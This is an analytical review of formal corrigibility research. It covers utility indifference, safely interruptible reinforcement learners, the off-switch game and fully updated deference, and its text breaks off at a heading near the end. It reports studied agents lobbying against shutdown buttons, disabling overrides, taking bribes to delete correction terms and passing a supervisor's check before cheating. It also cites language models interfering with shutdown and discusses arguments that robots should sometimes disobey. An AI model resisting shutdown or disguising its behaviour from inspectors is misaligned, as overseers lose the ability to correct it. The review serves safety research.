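Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* tries to repair the indifference method by adding a "safety layer" to the utility function of an agent that may be arbitrarily capable. Holtman tests the design in a simulation where the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. The agent receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button that stands for a decision to end petrol-car production. After that, each petrol car reduces its reward by 2. People will press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent interferes. In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

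The uncorrected agent lobbied to delay the button press at every level of lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried, and at the highest levels it delayed the press for the factory's whole life. Adjusting the rewards by hand can prevent this, but the adjustment has to be precise. At one level of lobbying power, an electric car had to be worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

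Holtman's correction term makes the adjustment automatically, at the moment of the press:

*f* = (value of continuing with the normal goal from here) − (value of pursuing the shutdown goal from here)

The 2015 formula averages over the cases in which nobody presses the button. Holtman's formula starts from the actual state of the world when somebody has pressed it and calculates what the agent could have achieved if its goal had not changed. It also avoids averaging over cases without a press, which is undefined when a press is certain. With the new term, the simulated agent did not lobby at any level of lobbying power that Holtman tested.

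Holtman's agent also gambled more sensibly in a simulated version of the arm example. An agent could bet a step's production double or nothing, and an arm pressed the button if the agent lost. An agent using a version of the 2015 formula took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent refused it below 50%, was indifferent at 50%, and accepted it above that. But building the arm used no resources in this simulation, so the agent had no reason not to build it, and a lost bet still led to a press. Holtman proposes ensuring that building such an arm uses significant resources.

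The first five of the paper's six requirements come from Soares and colleagues. Holtman supports the claim to meet them in very different ways.

| Requirement | Main support in the paper |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down properly after a press | Proof, under three constraints |
| 2. Have no incentive to prevent a press | Physical design that makes disabling the button costly |
| 3. Have no incentive to cause a press | Physical design that makes causing a press costly |
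| 4. Build only sub-agents and successors that also obey | A proof about successors under further assumptions, and an expected tendency for sub-agents |
| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Proof, under three constraints |
| 6. Maintain what a successful shutdown will need | A large penalty, if the surroundings are not hostile |

Holtman proves equations for only requirements 1 and 5. The proof of 5 establishes more than the requirement's wording suggests, because an agent that acts as if its goal will never change gains nothing by delaying the change. But the agent's normal goal could still give it a separate reason to interfere with the button. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone when disabling it reduced that step's production by 1%, and disabled or pressed it when doing so raised production by 1%. So Holtman wants designers to ensure that interference sets back the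 agent's normal goal. He suggests, among other things, a control centre that keeps sending the agent coded messages permitting it to continue. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a button press. This partly addresses the decay problem, since a broken link would stop the agent instead of leaving it out of control.

Requirement 6 deals with another part of the problem. In one simulation, the agent can give up a single car early on to prevent a later fault that would leave it unable to make electric cars, its task after the button press. With the correction term alone, it doesn't give up the car. Holtman therefore subtracts 10,000 whenever the agent's prospects under the shutdown goal fall below a minimum, and then it does. This works, but it is open to the complaint about stipulated aversion. A penalty equivalent to 5,000 petrol cars determines the agent's choice in advance, and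 it protects only what the shutdown goal measures. Holtman gives the example of a sub-agent that makes petrol engines. The shutdown goal counts only finished cars, so the penalty gives the main agent no reason to make sure that anyone can stop the engine line. For cases like this, he relies on an expectation that advanced agents will prefer sub-agents they can redirect, because their own plans may change.

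### What counts as a non-hostile universe

Holtman claims his result only for "non-hostile universes", and he uses two invented animals to explain why. The Unstoppable Weasel gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring until it scrambles the reward function. No agent could be corrigible in a universe with such a weasel. The Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then starts lobbying against the button press.

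A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the number of cars needed to sway the agent, which now refuses 5,004 but accepts 5,006. Holtman warns against simply making the penalty even larger, because the agent might then devote many resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites, or give two cars to anyone who made a barely credible threat to alter its reward function.

Holtman's proof excludes the Cat and the Weasel with a constraint he calls C1, which requires that the agent's reward function stay the same whatever the agent chooses to do. The proof also assumes that the reward calculations (C2) and the physical world (C3) do not depend on which reward function is inside the agent.

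Holtman could not complete the proof without C3, so he asked whether an agent could do anything to make C3 false. He found that the agent could build a device that detects the shutdown goal inside its computer and then sabotages electric-car production. The device lowers the value of pursuing the shutdown goal, and the correction term subtracts that value, so the agent's compensation goes up. In simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an *earlier* button press to receive the compensation sooner. Holtman then designed a better correction term whose proof does not need C2 or C3. The attempt to prove a theorem thus exposed a route to bad behaviour and led to a design without that route, which suggests that the result is not empty.

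C1 is harder to defend. An agent can resist correction by changing itself, and C1 assumes that this agent never changes itself in a way that alters its reward function. Holtman does prove that an agent has an incentive to keep its shutdown goal intact. Suppose a faithful successor would score 10 by the shutdown goal after a press, and a corrupted one would score 7. The correction deducts 10 in both cases, so the agent expects to lose 3 by creating the corrupted successor. A bribe worth 4 would outweigh that loss. On this route, the missing-action complaint is partly right, because the central proof excludes the cases in which the agent has enough reason to change itself. Holtman thinks some version of C1 is unavoidable.

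### The dispute with Yudkowsky and Turner

Holtman later cited the paper in a forum post as an example of a design that provably meets more of the 2015 criteria. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, replied that he had not yet looked at the paper but would be very surprised if it lived up to its abstract, which he thought made very large claims. Holtman said he was puzzled because the claims did not seem so large to him.

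Alex Turner, known for theorems about when agents seek power, agreed with Yudkowsky. He suspected that the paper dealt with corrigibility only in a very narrow sense, in which the agent is indifferent to the event "somebody pressed the button", given a known environment and a way to pick out that event in the agent's model of the world. He said that nobody knows how to pick out such things reliably, and that the paper should state that it assumes a way to do so. He thought that a corrigible agent would leave the button alone, but that specifying indifference would not be enough to produce one. His main complaint was that Holtman had proved that an agent has a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations, and had then called the agent corrigible. Turner said that he writes "POWER" for the quantity in his theorems and "power" for the ordinary idea, so that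 readers do not confuse them.

He also explained why it would be a breakthrough if the paper really showed how to make any utility maximiser corrigible. He could then give an arbitrarily clever agent a bad goal, and the method would guarantee that the agent let people switch it off while still doing something useful.

Holtman replied that two people had now objected to the paper without reading all of it, and he blamed "utopian" expectations of what mathematics can do. Anyone who hopes for a proof of perfect safety under all circumstances will be disappointed, because real theorems depend on boundary conditions. The abstract mentions non-hostile universes, and much of the paper is about where the result breaks down. He argued that it is significant progress to show that a certain property is impossible unless some condition holds. He offered methods that leave a low but non-zero risk of failure,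 which is what safety engineers usually work with. He accepted that Turner's description of the paper's language was broadly correct, but thought it normal for a mathematical paper to use a word both informally and as shorthand for the properties it defines.

Turner answered that he had had about half an hour for the paper, had read about six pages, and was mainly judging the abstract. He did not deny that the paper might contain good work, but he still read the abstract as a claim about how safe advanced agents would be in practice, which is not the usual kind of mathematical claim. He also asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from its button could tell a person pressing it from a rock falling on it. Holtman said that his agent doesn't try to tell them apart and stops in either case. He preferred an occasional accidental stop to relying on a system for recognising rocks in an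 emergency.

Holtman's argument about the rock is the stronger one, at least for a simple stop button. His complaint about the half-hour reading is also reasonable. The paper states that it assumes the agent's sensors work as described and that fooling them is out of scope. This is close to the admission Turner wanted, and Turner may not have read that far. But Turner is right about the language, and six pages were enough to support that complaint. The abstract defines a corrigible agent as one that will not resist authorised attempts to change its goals, then promises a layer that adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced agents. A reader would naturally take the word in its ordinary sense both times. Yet the second version of the paper cites later work by Holtman in which an agent satisfies all six requirements and still does some "lobbying for other reasons".

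So the charge of redefinition is right about the paper's headline but not about its theorems, which would be just as informative under a narrower name. The complaint about unverifiable premises is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the result. The safety layer requires a reward function that designers can write down and extend with a correction term, and a way for the agent to calculate what it would have achieved under a different goal. Developers of a trained neural network may have neither. Even if they had both, C1 would require them to know that nothing the agent might meet, whether a rival company, a thief or its own mistake, would ever make it worthwhile for the agent to give up the correction term.

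## Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Holtman's safety layer needs an explicit reward function that someone can extend. In 2016 Armstrong, working with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, looked for a similar kind of indifference in how an agent learns. They studied *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually settles on a policy that brings more reward. In *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented the work as a new approach to corrigibility.

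Orseau and Armstrong begin with a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. The robot therefore has more reason to stay inside than its owners intended. The reward function was correct, but people's interventions changed the task the robot was learning.

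### An interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to stop treating interruptions as events in the robot's surroundings. In their model, an interruption briefly replaces the agent's own policy π with an *interruption policy*, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. A function I determines whether an interruption should start in a given state, and a number θ limits how often it takes effect. The probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s* is:

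θI(*s*) × π_INT(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θI(*s*)) × π(*a* | *s*)

Here π_INT is the interruption policy, and I and θ describe how reliably the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not how likely anybody is to press it. The model therefore stipulates obedience to a press. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to groups of learning agents, points out that any policy can be made interruptible in this way. The theorems are about how repeated interruptions affect what the agent learns.

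A policy is *safely interruptible* if, despite learning from interrupted experience, it eventually does as well as the best policy for the task without interruptions. This must hold for any I and any interruption policy, with some sequence of values of θ that rises to 1. The strong version requires the gap between the two policies' values to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time. In both versions, the agent should come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

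θ cannot be 1 from the start because the agent has to explore, and a robot that people always stop at the door will never learn what lies outside. One schedule that works for Q-learning sets θ at step *t* to 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. With *c* = 0.01, only 0.07% would fail, but the agent would get a hundredth as many chances to try its own actions where people want to interrupt it.

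The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. These conditions fit a robot that people repeatedly stop and restart, but not one that they switch off permanently.

### Why Q-learning and Sarsa part ways

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(*s*, *a*), which give the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After every step, the algorithm moves the latest estimate towards a target. If the step earned a reward *r* and led to state *s*′, the targets are:

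Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest Q(*s*′, *a*′) for any action *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + γ × Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

The factor γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning's update uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent then takes a different one. Sarsa's update uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which the interruption policy chooses during an interruption.

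The following example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. An agent at a door can STAY IN, which yields 1, or GO OUT to a yard. In the yard, WORK yields 2 and STOP yields 0, but an override forces the agent to STOP 60% of the time. Leave out discounting and suppose that exploration has faded away. Both algorithms learn that WORK is worth 2 and STOP is worth 0, but they value going out differently:

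Q-learning: the higher of 2 and 0 = 2

Sarsa: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8

The Q-learning agent goes out, but the Sarsa agent stays in, showing the bias that worried the warehouse owners. We can then add an action that lets the agent disable the override before going out but reduces its reward by 0.1.

| Action | Value under Q-learning | Value under Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 1 | 1 |
| Go out | 2 | 0.8 |
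| Disable the override, then go out | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Sarsa now favours disabling the override. Q-learning does not, because its estimates never included the override as a loss, so disabling it looks like a waste of 0.1. As a result, the Q-learning agent actually earns an average of 0.8 per trip, less than it would get by staying indoors and less than half of what the Sarsa agent earns.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense under the conditions above, and that Sarsa is not, even in the weak sense. In their counterexample, Sarsa chooses between a route that gives a reward of 0.9 per step and one that gives 1 per step but passes through a state where the override can force a step with no reward. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the second route is worth 2 without interruptions. It is worth at most 1.75 when the override takes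 effect at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to take the first route, which is worth 1.8.

Safe Sarsa repairs Sarsa with a small change: its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the override imposed. In the yard, the policy's action would be WORK, so Safe Sarsa values going out at 2 and does not interfere with the override.

### An ideal agent that plans

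Orseau and Armstrong admit that Q-learning and Sarsa need strong assumptions about the environment, so they also consider an idealised agent that no computer could run. It has a list of every deterministic environment that a computer program could describe, and it follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. It sometimes acts at random for a while to rule out wrong candidates. They proved that a version that explores more often is safely interruptible in the weak sense. Without the extra exploration, θ would have to rise so slowly that over a third of interruptions would still fail after a million steps.

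They offer this agent as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Thorstad lists the paper among the formal results that people use to argue that shutdown need not be difficult. The agent does refute the claim that *every* sufficiently clever agent would resist. It also weakens Arbital's complaint that the method does not cover an AI that foresees being switched off, since this agent plans ahead. But it plans using models of its surroundings, which do not include the override, so it always plans as though it will carry out whatever it decides to do. Arbital's complaint still applies to an agent that knows it runs on a machine with an off switch and uses that knowledge in its plans.

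### What the model omits, and why the contrast is still informative

The model lets an agent resist in one way, by moving to a state where I is zero, which disables the switch. Sarsa does this in the example. The agent cannot modify itself, because no action can rewrite the override or the learning rule. It also cannot manipulate an overseer's beliefs, because the model contains no overseer with beliefs. An agent could build a machine that keeps working during interruptions. The override would not stop that machine, and the definition of safe interruptibility would not count this as a failure.

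The definition also doesn't address whether an agent lets the override decay or disables it as a by-product of pursuing reward. If maintaining the override reduced reward by 0.1, Q-learning would value maintenance at 1.9 and neglect at 2, so it would let the override decay, much as an agent with utility indifference lets its button decay. If disabling the override increased reward by 0.1, Q-learning would value that at 2.1 and do it. The agent would still meet the definition, because the best policy for the uninterrupted task also disables the override, so the term "safely interruptible" suggests more safety than the definition guarantees.

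For the route to resistance that it does contain, though, the result is one of the better answers to the charge of emptiness. Both agents face the same yard, the same override and the same penalty for disabling it, yet only one resists, so the theorem draws a real comparison. The complaint about stipulated aversion has little force here, since neither learning rule mentions interruptions and both are decades older than the theorem. The premise about the learning rule is also unusually easy to verify, because developers choose the algorithm and can read its code without having to discover what a trained network prefers.

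The result depends on the algorithm recording the action that the agent *actually* took. If it instead recorded WORK whenever the agent had chosen WORK, even when the override made it STOP, the estimate for WORK would fall to 0.8. Q-learning would then also assign going out a value of 0.8, and it would favour disabling the override, just as Sarsa does.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They built a small grid in which an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal. One square in a narrow corridor has a 50% chance of trapping the agent until the episode ends, but a button off the direct path disables the trap. They trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the results of its own current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button, as the theory predicted,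 but only after they changed the code to record the action imposed on the agent. They had also switched off a standard feature that learns from several steps of actual rewards at a time, because it would have made Rainbow partly like Sarsa. So the result extended to neural networks that the proofs do not cover, but an engineer could easily lose it by accident.

### How other training methods respond

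Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or *off-policy*, like Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this is the wrong distinction. They generalised the override to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including one that depends on the agent's whole policy, so their model can include a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent proceed.

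They distinguish two ways of getting around such a rule. An agent can steer towards situations where the rule interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from oversight. Or it can shape its own policy so that the rule doesn't trigger, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. They proved which of these each training objective encourages:

- Q-learning encourages neither. Nor does Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same update as Safe Sarsa and is on-policy.
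- Empirical Sarsa, which learns from the actions actually taken, encourages steering but not disguise.
- Direct reward maximisation encourages both. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn most, are an example.

To test this, Langlois and Everitt gave agents a task with a flawed reward function. An agent chooses to do the task in a simulation or for real, and 10% of the time it gets the option it did not choose. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before any real attempt, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task, and the agent loses 3. Each algorithm settled on the same policy in all 100 training runs. The averages in the table follow from these payoffs.

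| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and behaved honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies beat that by finding a policy that passes the supervisor's test and then cheats. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are no more honest. They try to cheat every time and get caught every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these agents are arguably preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. That seems right as long as the supervisor's check works. These results also show that an agent's failure to resist interruption is little evidence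 about its other behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong assumed a correct reward function, and their theorem gives no guarantee when the function is wrong.

Another drawback is that an algorithm that ignores an overseer's changes to its actions also ignores changes caused by damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt also used versions of two of the 2017 grids, the one with the off switch and one with a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the overseer's override as a change to the agent's action and the whisky's effect as part of the environment, but they need to know in advance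 how to classify each change.

These results support the view that the theorem is substantive. They show that a plausible guess about on-policy learning is wrong, and they reveal a drawback that nobody would want to introduce by assumption.

### Language-model agents

Developers of today's language-model agents mostly use methods other than Q-learning and Sarsa. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and DPO as the canonical ones. The first three are *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left it open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE in one small experiment, with three levers that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and a rule that favoured whichever levers the policy made unlikely. Evolution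 strategies exploited the rule and averaged 0.55, while Q-learning ignored it and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE neither exploited nor ignored the rule, and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

GRPO has the agent attempt a task several times and compares each attempt's total reward with the group's average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. In the yard example, suppose that five attempts go straight out and five disable the override first. Typically, two of the first five earn 2 and three earn nothing, while the other five earn 1.9 each. Going straight out then averages 0.8, below the group's average of 1.35, and disabling the override averages 1.9, so training makes disabling more likely. This is only a toy calculation, but it agrees with what an agent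 trained with A2C, another policy-gradient method, learned to do in the warehouse grid.

Excluding an overseer's override from the training update would probably not fix this. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) excludes text returned by the model's tools, so that only text the model wrote affects the update. If developers excluded the override in the same way, the interrupted attempt would still have a low total reward, which would count against the model's earlier decision to go out. A method closer to Safe Sarsa would have to estimate what reward the attempt would have received without the interruption. Leike and colleagues mention a similar proposal, which continues an interrupted episode in simulation, but such a simulation could be hard to build for an agent that works with real software and people.

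There is little direct evidence. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models without explaining the goal or the rewards. On the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the best possible safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked into the square and, once shut down, concluded that it must have picked the item up. GPT-4.1-mini scored about −46 on both reward and safety. Episodes were limited to 50 steps, and each step in the original grid reduced the reward by 1, so a score that low suggests that the model seldom reached the goal. It is therefore weak evidence of how the model responds to interruptions. Çağatan and Zhao later trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on other grids, and they did not test whether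 training with interruptions teaches a language model to avoid them.

A language model can also learn what an off switch is from the text it was trained on, before anyone has interrupted it. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. They tested finished models, so their experiment cannot show whether interruptions during training affected this behavior. Safe interruptibility concerns only what an agent learns from being interrupted, so a training method with this property would not remove a tendency to resist that the model had picked up elsewhere.

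## The off-switch game

A safely interruptible learner gains nothing from an interruption and goes on valuing its actions as though it hadn't happened. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts instead from the idea that people who press an off switch usually have a reason, so a robot meant to serve them should treat the press as evidence that it was about to do something bad. Such a robot would have a positive reason to keep its switch working, which neither an indifferent agent nor a Q-learner has.

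### How the game works

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative. The human knows its value but can't write out her preferences in full, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's payoff is whatever the human gets. It moves first and has three options:

- It can *act* straight away and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch.
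- It can *switch itself off*, which is worth 0.
- It can *wait*, which means announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise. Waiting therefore brings the larger of U and 0, or max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and stopping without knowing U. The best it can expect is the larger of E[U], the average value of acting, and 0. The theorem is that waiting is never worse:

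E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The proof is that max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because it avoids the losses that acting would bring and keeps the gains that switching off would forgo. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

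For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2:

ACT: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

SWITCH OFF: 0

WAIT: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot waits, although it is 80% sure the human will approve. The human's judgement adds 4 to its expected utility, so it would also give up as much as 4 to repair a broken switch, and it would not build a factory on top of the switch to gain less than 4. An indifferent agent would let its button decay rather than give up any utility to maintain it. On this point, the off-switch game comes closer to what Soares and colleagues asked for than utility indifference or safe interruptibility does.

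### A robot that can disobey

In this model, disabling the switch has no penalty and the robot has no built-in aversion to doing it. An ordinary maximiser in the same position would disable it. Suppose a robot has a fixed objective that values the action at exactly 4, and it faces the same human, who will switch it off one time in five, always wrongly by the robot's objective. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and acting is worth 4, so the robot bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain about U has reason to wait only if the human is rational.

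Uncertainty about U isn't enough to make the robot wait either; the human's choices must also depend on U. If lightning hit the switch one time in five, the stops would have nothing to do with U. Even the uncertain robot would then expect only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from leaving the switch connected, and would disconnect it.

Those choices need not be perfect. If the human makes the wrong one with probability *e*, the calculation becomes:

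WAIT: 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

Once *e* exceeds one third, waiting is worth less than 4 and the robot bypasses the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this kind of disobedience as correct. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, which they think should not offer the toddler an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and three of the game's four inventors, goes further and concludes that in the long term robots should decide intelligently when to obey.

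So the missing-action complaint fails here, at least for disabling the switch, since the robot can do that and sometimes should. The complaint about stipulated aversion fails too. A critic can still object that the model stipulates the robot's goal, which is to maximise the human's utility, and that building a robot with this goal is most of the problem. This is a large assumption, but it is different from assuming that the robot won't resist, since the toddler's car has exactly this goal and still resists.

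The toddler example also shows that the result falls far short of shutdownability, since this robot lets someone stop it only when it expects their decision to be good enough. Calling the robot corrigible without qualification would invite the complaint that the term has been redefined.

### Which human mistakes lead to resistance

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They treat a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has her own utility function and sometimes its exact opposite. The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the chance that U is positive, the average value of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the chance that the human chooses correctly in each case. (Their main theorem contains a misprint, which uses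 the chance that the human stops a bad action where it needs the chance that she allows one. The last line of the proof has it right, and gives 8 − 12*e* for the example above.)

A single error rate combines two kinds of mistake that affect the robot's choice differently. Let *x* be the chance that the human stops a good action and *y* the chance that she allows a bad one. Waiting is now worth 8(1 − *x*) − 4*y*, and the robot bypasses the human when 2*x* + *y* is greater than 1. If she never stops a good action, the robot has no reason to bypass her, even if she approves everything, because waiting is then worth the same as acting. But if she never allows a bad action and stops more than half of the good ones, the robot bypasses her. This is awkward for safety because a very cautious overseer is more likely to meet resistance than a careless one.

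Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed a milder pattern, in which the human errs often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The slope is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and a correction is when the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted part is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. The rest is what it gains because the human's choices depend on U, which grows as the robot becomes less certain.

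Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it useless, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose a sensible action to propose. In their calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore have to get the level of uncertainty roughly right, and the most damaging objections concern cases where they get it wrong.

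### A sign error in the reward function

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot maximises a human's reward while learning from her behaviour what that reward is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a robot whose programmers have made a mistake. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

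In 90% of cases the robot has the correct formula. In the other 10%, somebody has typed a plus instead of a minus, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, and the human's orders still carry information about it. But the risky action now looks better whatever θ is, so nothing the robot could learn would change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the human loses 50, which takes 2.5 off her average result. Since she can never gain more than 2, her average result is negative whatever orders she gives.

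The theorem doesn't apply to this robot because its beliefs are wrong in a way that evidence about θ can't correct. Carey tries several repairs:

- If programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. Her average result rises to 0.9.
- If the faulty robot can take a path around the place where the shutdown command works, it takes that path and the loss returns.
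- If the robot receives a large reward for shutting down, it does so even when its formula is correct, and produces nothing.
- If the robot receives a simple form of utility indifference, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the button has a slight cost, and avoids the button when doing so brings a slight benefit.

Carey points out that people want an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong. Designers who had specified the prior and the reward function perfectly could rely on the theorem, but they would need a switch least. Carey concludes that for everyone else, these theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

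*Should Robots be Obedient?* proposes a way for a robot to notice that its model is faulty. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, then checks whether its model would have predicted those orders. If not, it continues to obey permanently. In Carey's counterexample, the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the human choose "that action" every time, so its predictions look perfect. When the initial period ends, it performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore orders to shut down.

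This objection is correct, and the original paper left misspecified models to future work. But it is an objection about whether the premises hold. Carey could build a precise counterexample only because the theorem specifies which beliefs the robot needs, which is some evidence that the theorem isn't empty.

### A robot with nothing left to learn

In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition on the result, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are informative.

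We can add such an option to the worked example. The robot disables the switch, finds out U for itself at a cost *k*, and acts only if U is positive:

LEARN: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − *k* = 8 − *k*

WAIT: 8 − 12*e*

If the human errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 7.4, and the robot resists shutdown whenever learning lowers its payoff by less than 0.6. An arbitrarily small reduction is enough to make waiting better only when the human never errs.

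Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI that has learned all it can about people's preferences has no further reason to defer to them. If it expects to reach that point, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can finish learning. This would do little harm if the AI ended up with the right view of what people prefer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that infers human preferences so badly that it settles on making paperclips in people's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off because they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, and makes red paperclips despite everybody's objections.

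The post led to an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* and the founder of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people really want. He said that if its final estimate were 0.1% off, people would probably still do far better than they would on their own. He added that "do nothing, keep observing" is also an action in the game, so the AI should ask permission for it unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

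Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that any rule people currently know how to state would leave the AI's best estimate far from human values. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to correct the AI, but it still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule, so a single missing line of code could be fatal.

According to the post, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. On the narrower question of what the theorem proves, Yudkowsky has the better argument. Russell's point about asking permission assumes that waiting is the robot's best option, but in the example above it isn't, because the human sometimes errs and the robot can learn with little loss. His figure of 0.1% doesn't settle much either, because he defines it by the outcome, as an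 error that leaves people with at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. The two men disagree partly about whether a small error in the estimate would have such a small effect once a powerful AI acted on it.

A fully informed robot might still stop on command if it had learned that people want it to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* moves in this direction by attaching a shutdown instruction to every act in the game, so that the human communicates her wish to shut the robot down along with her other preferences. The robot then has a reason to stop that could remain even when it is no longer uncertain about the task, but only if it correctly understands how much the instruction matters to her.

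### A robot that knows things the human doesn't

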